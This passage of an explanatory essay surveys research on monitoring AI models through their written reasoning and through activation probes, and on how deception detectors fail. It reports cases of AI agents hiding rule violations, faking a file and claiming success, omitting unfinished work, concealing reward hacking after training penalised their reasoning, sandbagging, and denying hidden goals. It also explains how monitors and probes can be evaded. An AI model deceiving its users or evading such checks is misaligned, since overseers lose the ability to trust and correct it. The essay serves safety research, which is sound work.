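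A rule that blocks all email to outside addresses would stop the agent from emailing the sales figures to the competitor, however it had worded its plan, but would not stop it from sending them to the wrong colleague. Operators can add rules, but each covers only the harms that someone foresaw.

The operator also has to enforce the rule outside the model. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its written reasoning, the agent recognised a clear rule in its instructions and a way to comply, but it broke the rule and hid this from the user. A monitor that checked the action against the rule could have caught the violation, while one that read only the final message would have missed it. The agent's reasoning also revealed the violation, which suggests that it might be better to check actions against a model's private reasoning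 than against a plan it writes for others to read.

### Written reasoning as a plan

Many language models now write out a long chain of thought before they answer or act. A monitor can treat this text as a plan and look for harmful intentions, or for actions that don't fit the stated reasons. Unlike a probe, this monitor reads only the model's output, so it still has the problem that the same model produces both the plan and the actions. But the model may need this text to do its work, which isn't always true of an ordinary plan.

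Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. Information from the later layers can reach the earlier ones only through the words the model has written. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each can carry out one step of reasoning. A task with 600 steps, each depending on the one before, then takes at least ten passes through the layers, and the model has to write down intermediate results at least nine times.

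If severe harms such as sabotage or a complex cyberattack require long reasoning, and the model reasons in ordinary language, a monitor should be able to read the plan. A model that left the harmful steps out of its written reasoning to evade the monitor would lose its working memory for them, and so might fail to carry them out.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A monitor can use reasoning that a model writes out without needing to, but the model could stop writing it without losing any ability. They also list ways the argument from necessity could fail. The model might use words in a way that people can't understand, or write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. New designs may let models reason at length without words. Some serious harms may not need much reasoning. Emailing figures to a competitor takes one step, so the need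 to write out reasoning offers little protection in that example.

Studies by AI developers generally support monitoring a model's reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor could catch a model cheating on programming tasks far more effectively by reading its reasoning than by watching only its actions and outputs. The monitor could be weaker than the model it watched. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports a similar advantage in almost every setting, and finds that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. The academic version of that work, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), concludes that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable.

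OpenAI researchers also ran a test closer to the case of an agent that knows about the check. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks that asked 13 models to change how they reasoned, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. According to the academic version, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly, while longer reasoning lowered it.

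These results are encouraging but may not last. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning much better than other models do, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist. OpenAI also cautions that a model's ability to follow an instruction about wording is only a proxy for its ability to hide harmful aims.

### Reasoning that is necessary but incomplete

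A model could also leave out something important without trying to hide it. Earlier studies had found that a hint or bias could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that this happened because the questions were so easy that the model had already reached an answer and wrote its reasoning afterwards to justify it. They found that monitors worked almost perfectly on tasks where the model needed its reasoning.

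Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested whether monitoring a model's written reasoning is reliable when the model needs that reasoning to complete its task. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it.

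They then removed one fact at a time and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. If p₁ is its success rate with the fact and p₀ its rate without, the fact must have influenced at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, R is 10/50, or 20%.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid drug) influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never included either as a reason. The model hardly ever reached those answers without the reasoning, so the reasoning could not have been a justification for an answer the model already had.

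The missing fact seems to have had most of its influence by steering the model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. To test whether the influence came only at the end, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning written without the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

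Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring becomes reliable when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. Emmons and colleagues' near-perfect results probably came from such cases. An agent may need many such steps to work out how to break into a server, but none to slightly favour one supplier for a bad reason, because the preference can bias reasoning it would have done anyway. The experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so it is not yet known how often larger models leave out harmful motives in this way.

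*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes from the argument about necessity that developers need to measure what dangerous things a system can do without written reasoning before they rely on its written reasoning to show that it is safe.

### When training penalises the reasoning

All this assumes that training has not taught the model to write harmless-looking reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task.

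The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to passages that Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with hacking appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26% over the same period.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them unmentioned, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Anyone judging the training by the words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

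In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small training run that was not part of any production model, so the figures may not carry over to other models. But one would expect this result from training that rewards passing a check.

Other kinds of penalty may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a common penalty for drifting too far from a model's original behaviour. One model trained with it learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Its reasoning probably sounded honest because that was closer to what the original model would have written.

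Google cites its accidental run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on reasoning and publishes monitorability results for its new models. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could make reasoning unreadable.

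Some pressure on the reasoning may remain even if the reward never depends on it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answer to look good can change the reasoning too. Developers may also use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. Over many rounds, they would remove the flaws that models exploit openly and leave those that models exploit without saying so.

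## Does checking a probe against a model's output stop a model that knows of the check?

A model can leave a motive out of its written reasoning, and training can teach it to do so. A probe reads the activations that produce the words, so it does not depend on what the model writes about itself. If the probe gives a high score for deception while the output appears honest, the monitor raises an alarm.

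### Training a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for every token at each layer. To train a probe, developers collect texts labelled honest or deceptive, run them through the model and record the activations, often at a single layer near the middle. The simplest design is a linear probe. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, it computes

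p = σ((1/n) Σ_j w·x_j + b),

where x_j lists the activations for token j, n is the number of tokens, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until deceptive texts score close to 1 and honest ones close to 0. The language model itself stays the same.

The developers then choose the tolerance τ. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, set it so that 1% of a model's answers to everyday requests would trigger the alarm.

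Models present nearly every message as honest, so in practice the check often just tests whether p exceeds τ. Some designs make the comparison explicit by adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" The monitor fills in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer, and the probe scores both. If the model lied earlier, "Yes" is a second lie and "No" is a confession, so "Yes" should score higher. If the model was honest, "No" should score higher. Subtracting one score from the other removes any bias that the conversation's topic adds to both.

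### How well do probes work before anyone attacks them?

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated applications, with added pressure such as a corrupted file or an order from someone in authority. One agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and told the user it had sent the printable label. A language model judged which reports were deceptive by comparing them with the record of each agent's actions.

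A probe trained to detect explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. The table shows how many of the 37 runs with such claims the probe caught. The last column is a rough calculation for an honest run of 16 turns, the average length, and assumes false alarms on different turns are independent.

| False positive rate per turn | Runs with false claims caught | Chance of a false alarm in an honest run |
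|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

AUROC is the average detection rate over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, and most of that range is useless to an operator. A detector that caught nothing at false positive rates below 2% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.98. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that even an AUROC of 0.998 does not show that a probe has identified malicious content.

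Zhang and colleagues also probed a different model from the ones that made the false claims. They replayed transcripts from Gemini models through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed its activations. Their result shows that a second model's activations differ when it reads a report that contradicts the record. It does not show whether a probe can find something that the first model knew but never wrote.

### Lies that leave no trace in the text

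In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on lies that no reader could identify from the text. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement the model should know is false, and trained the probes on up to 152,980 of them. Each false statement contradicts either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the same labels work for any competent model. About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with a follow-up question and a true or false answer added.

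The four detector designs compared ranged from sets of linear probes to a small transformer that reads six layers across the whole final exchange. Detection improved as the training set grew and had not levelled off at the largest size.

One test gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task as well. On the SHADE-Arena scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest language model that read the agents' actions. The gap was much wider for the largest Qwen model at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a text monitor did. But Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test data, and the text monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, which is often the most revealing part.

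The test for the lies that leave no trace used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models might give the same denial, but it would be true for one and a lie for the other. The probe received the denials without the reasoning behind them.

| Models | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five with various hidden goals | 90.4% to 99.7% |
| Two with a hidden belief about the user's gender | 81% and 83% |
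| One that deliberately does badly at maths | 63% |

The last figure rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that, without the example, the model did not believe it had the goal. Probes also did well on models developed in China that make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, with every probe design reaching an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest of these models.

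These results show that activations can reveal a lie when the words do not, but not that a probe is the only way to find it. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how likely it was to admit the lie rather than deny it. This method needs only the model's probabilities for the two answers. Its median AUROC on the eight models was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the transformer probe.

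Cooney and colleagues, who built seven of the eight models, had much less success with their own probes. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe of an established design scored 0.85 when the model was prompted to lie, but 0.52 when it was trained to lie. Between the same two conditions, a probe applied to the model's reply to "did you lie in the last message?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

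Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so they ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time, but the tolerance set on everyday requests was poorly suited to separating them. *Telling FIBS* reports mainly AUROC for these models, and AUROC doesn't measure this problem. The tolerance is easy to get wrong even in simple tests. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the threshold code of a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

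### Comparing a probe with the output's confidence

A monitor could also use a probe to look for factual mistakes, and raise an alarm when the probe indicates one but the model sounds sure of its answer. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against relying on this check in *Detection Without Correction*. They asked seven small models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict which answers were wrong. They compared the probes with a simple measure of confidence, the probability each model gave to the words of its own answer.

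Confidence predicted mistakes better than the probe did in five of the seven models, including every model with at least 410 million parameters. (Roy and colleagues say six in their text, but their results show five.) For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe.

If the probe is less accurate than the model's confidence, a disagreement between them will often be the probe's error. Suppose half the answers are wrong, confidence classifies 75% of answers correctly, the probe classifies 67% correctly, and their errors are independent. When the probe indicates a mistake and confidence does not, the answer is correct about 60% of the time, so most alarms based on this disagreement are false. A monitor would work better if it combined the two signals and gave more weight to confidence.

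This finding is about mistakes and may not hold for lies. A model that is guessing tends to spread its probability over several answers, while a model that is lying may put most of its probability on one. The models tested were also small and old by current standards. Even on mistakes, the probe had the advantage that it could give a reading before the model began its answer.

### The shortage of clear examples

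Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet establish how well a deception detector works. Testing one requires clear examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. They find that most existing examples have another plausible explanation.

Some deceptive behavior may be reflexive. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum.

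Others may be fiction. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the role of a secret service agent guarding documents after a security breach, and the President asked whether the documents were safe. The model described its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured him that they were. The test counts this answer as dishonest, but these descriptions suggest that the model was writing a story.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Gemini may have believed its false claim to be Qwen, in which case it was not lying.

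Existing methods reduce these doubts but don't remove them. *Telling FIBS* looks for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, but researchers still need to know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues checked their models' beliefs by reading their reasoning and testing their behaviour. One model, trained to believe that the user was a woman, used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, then denied knowing the user's gender. This is one of the clearer examples of a lie because the denial contradicts the translation.

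Cooney and colleagues point out that this method is circular. Researchers can label a lie only if the model reveals it somewhere, so their tests contain only lies that were revealed. The tests would exclude a model that also hid its belief in its reasoning and behaviour, which is the model a developer would most want a probe to catch.

Even perfect labels would not guarantee that a probe works on new kinds of lie. Smith and colleagues note that the model's internal states would also need to share some feature whenever it deceives. Their extreme example is a model that is just a huge table of stored answers. Some of the answers might look like strategic deception, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the rest.

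### An outsider with gradients

The results from attacks on image models apply most directly to an outsider who has the model's weights. A probe is a simple function of the activations, so the attacker can add its score as another condition in the search, as Carlini and Wagner did with the scores of the detectors they defeated. A linear probe computes only a single weighted sum, and checking one direction among thousands usually makes the attack only slightly harder.

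But feature matching, which undermines checks like NIC, only partly transfers to language models. On images, matched activations pass the check and also produce the label the attacker wants. A harmful prompt with exactly the same activations as a harmless one would get the harmless answer. The activations must differ somewhere for the attack to do damage, and a probe that read that difference would be hard to evade.

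It is uncertain whether today's probes read the part of a model's activations that causes its behaviour. Roy and colleagues tried to correct models' mistakes by shifting the activations along the probe's direction, but this failed in all 42 combinations of model and shift strength. They suggest that the direction may accompany mistakes without causing them, or that the shift was too crude. If the direction only accompanies the behaviour, the probe has the same weakness as the check on the blank borders of MNIST digits, and an attacker can satisfy it while keeping the behaviour.

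Google's experience suggests that adaptive attacks can still succeed against probes, even though text is harder to attack than images and developers can keep a model's weights secret. Kramár and colleagues describe probes that Google has deployed in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. These probes look for harmful requests rather than lies by the model, but an attacker faces a similar problem with either kind.

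Google uses the probes mainly because they need little compute. They reuse activations that the model has already computed, and the best ones match a language model's accuracy with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Much of the work went into handling long prompts. A probe that averages its score over 10,000 tokens gives a harmful 50-token passage only 0.5% of the weight, so the team built probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short passages instead.

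Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage design. The probe clears prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. It adds no protection against an attacker who can get the probe's score below the lower threshold, because the probe then clears the prompt without sending it to the language model.

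Probes are not yet standard. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) names several obstacles, including the difficulty of telling attacks on a computer system from efforts to defend it, and the overhead of scoring every token when the probe isn't built into the software that runs the model.

### A model that knows of the probe

A model that has only read about the probe is in a much weaker position than this outsider, because it has no gradients and few attempts. Image attackers could test each change against a copy of the detector before submitting anything, so their success is weak evidence about whether a model that cannot run such tests would evade the probe.

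There is little direct evidence either way. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors under adversarial pressure, and they call for contests between a team that trains models against the detectors and a team that tries to catch those models. The agents in *Telling FIBS* were told to pursue a hidden task, which is different from knowing that a probe is reading them. Models have so far been poor at controlling their written reasoning on request. Controlling activations is probably harder, but tests of written reasoning can't establish that.

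A model that knows what the probe looks for could still use that knowledge to mislead people without stating anything false. In one *AgentDecept* run, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It added the songs but abandoned the removals, and reported only the additions. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes do not aim to detect statements that are misleading but true. Zhang and colleagues did train probes for omissions and evasive wording, but only two of the 39 deceptive runs in their test were of those kinds.

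Avoiding false statements limits how a model can deceive. If the monitor asks, "Did you remove the songs?", a model that didn't remove them has to admit it, lie, or visibly dodge the question. Specific follow-up questions therefore leave less room for true but misleading answers, if the person writing them knows what to ask about.

A probe also cannot flag a false statement that the model believes at the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved like the original model for customers on the free tier. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. The model may have "believed" its denials to free users, since it had no such goal in that setting. A developer who probed the model only on the free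 tier would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Training that rewards passing the check

Training can change a model's activations and behaviour together, whereas an image attacker has to leave the network alone. So an argument that a particular lie must leave a particular trace holds only for the current model. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, and Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, found that training that uses a probe's results can produce either honest models or models that deceive without setting off the probe.

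According to Cundy and Gleave, the result is so uncertain because a lie that the detector misses still earns the highest reward if people prefer deceptive answers when they do not notice the deception. Flagging some lies therefore does not remove the incentive to lie. Cundy and Gleave still expect developers to use such detectors in training, because having experts check every answer is expensive.

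FAR.AI, the research group behind *Telling FIBS*, says in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that lie detectors could help train honest models if the detectors withstood the pressure of training, but that research has not yet reached that point.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to break out of them. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but does not explain how or say whether the classifier reads activations or text.

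A monitor's verdict can enter training by accident even when a developer has decided to keep it out. Anthropic found that misconfigured software had trained some models on their written reasoning, so it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. The same kind of training error made the model in a Gemini 4 Argon training run hide its shortcuts. Similar misconfiguration could let a probe's score affect the reward.

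A probe kept out of the model's training can still go out of date, because an update to the model can change the activations the probe reads. Developers then have to retrain the probe and set its tolerance again. The transcripts in *Telling FIBS* make retraining easier because their labels do not depend on the model, but setting the tolerance requires new examples of the updated model's honest behaviour in the contexts where the probe will run.
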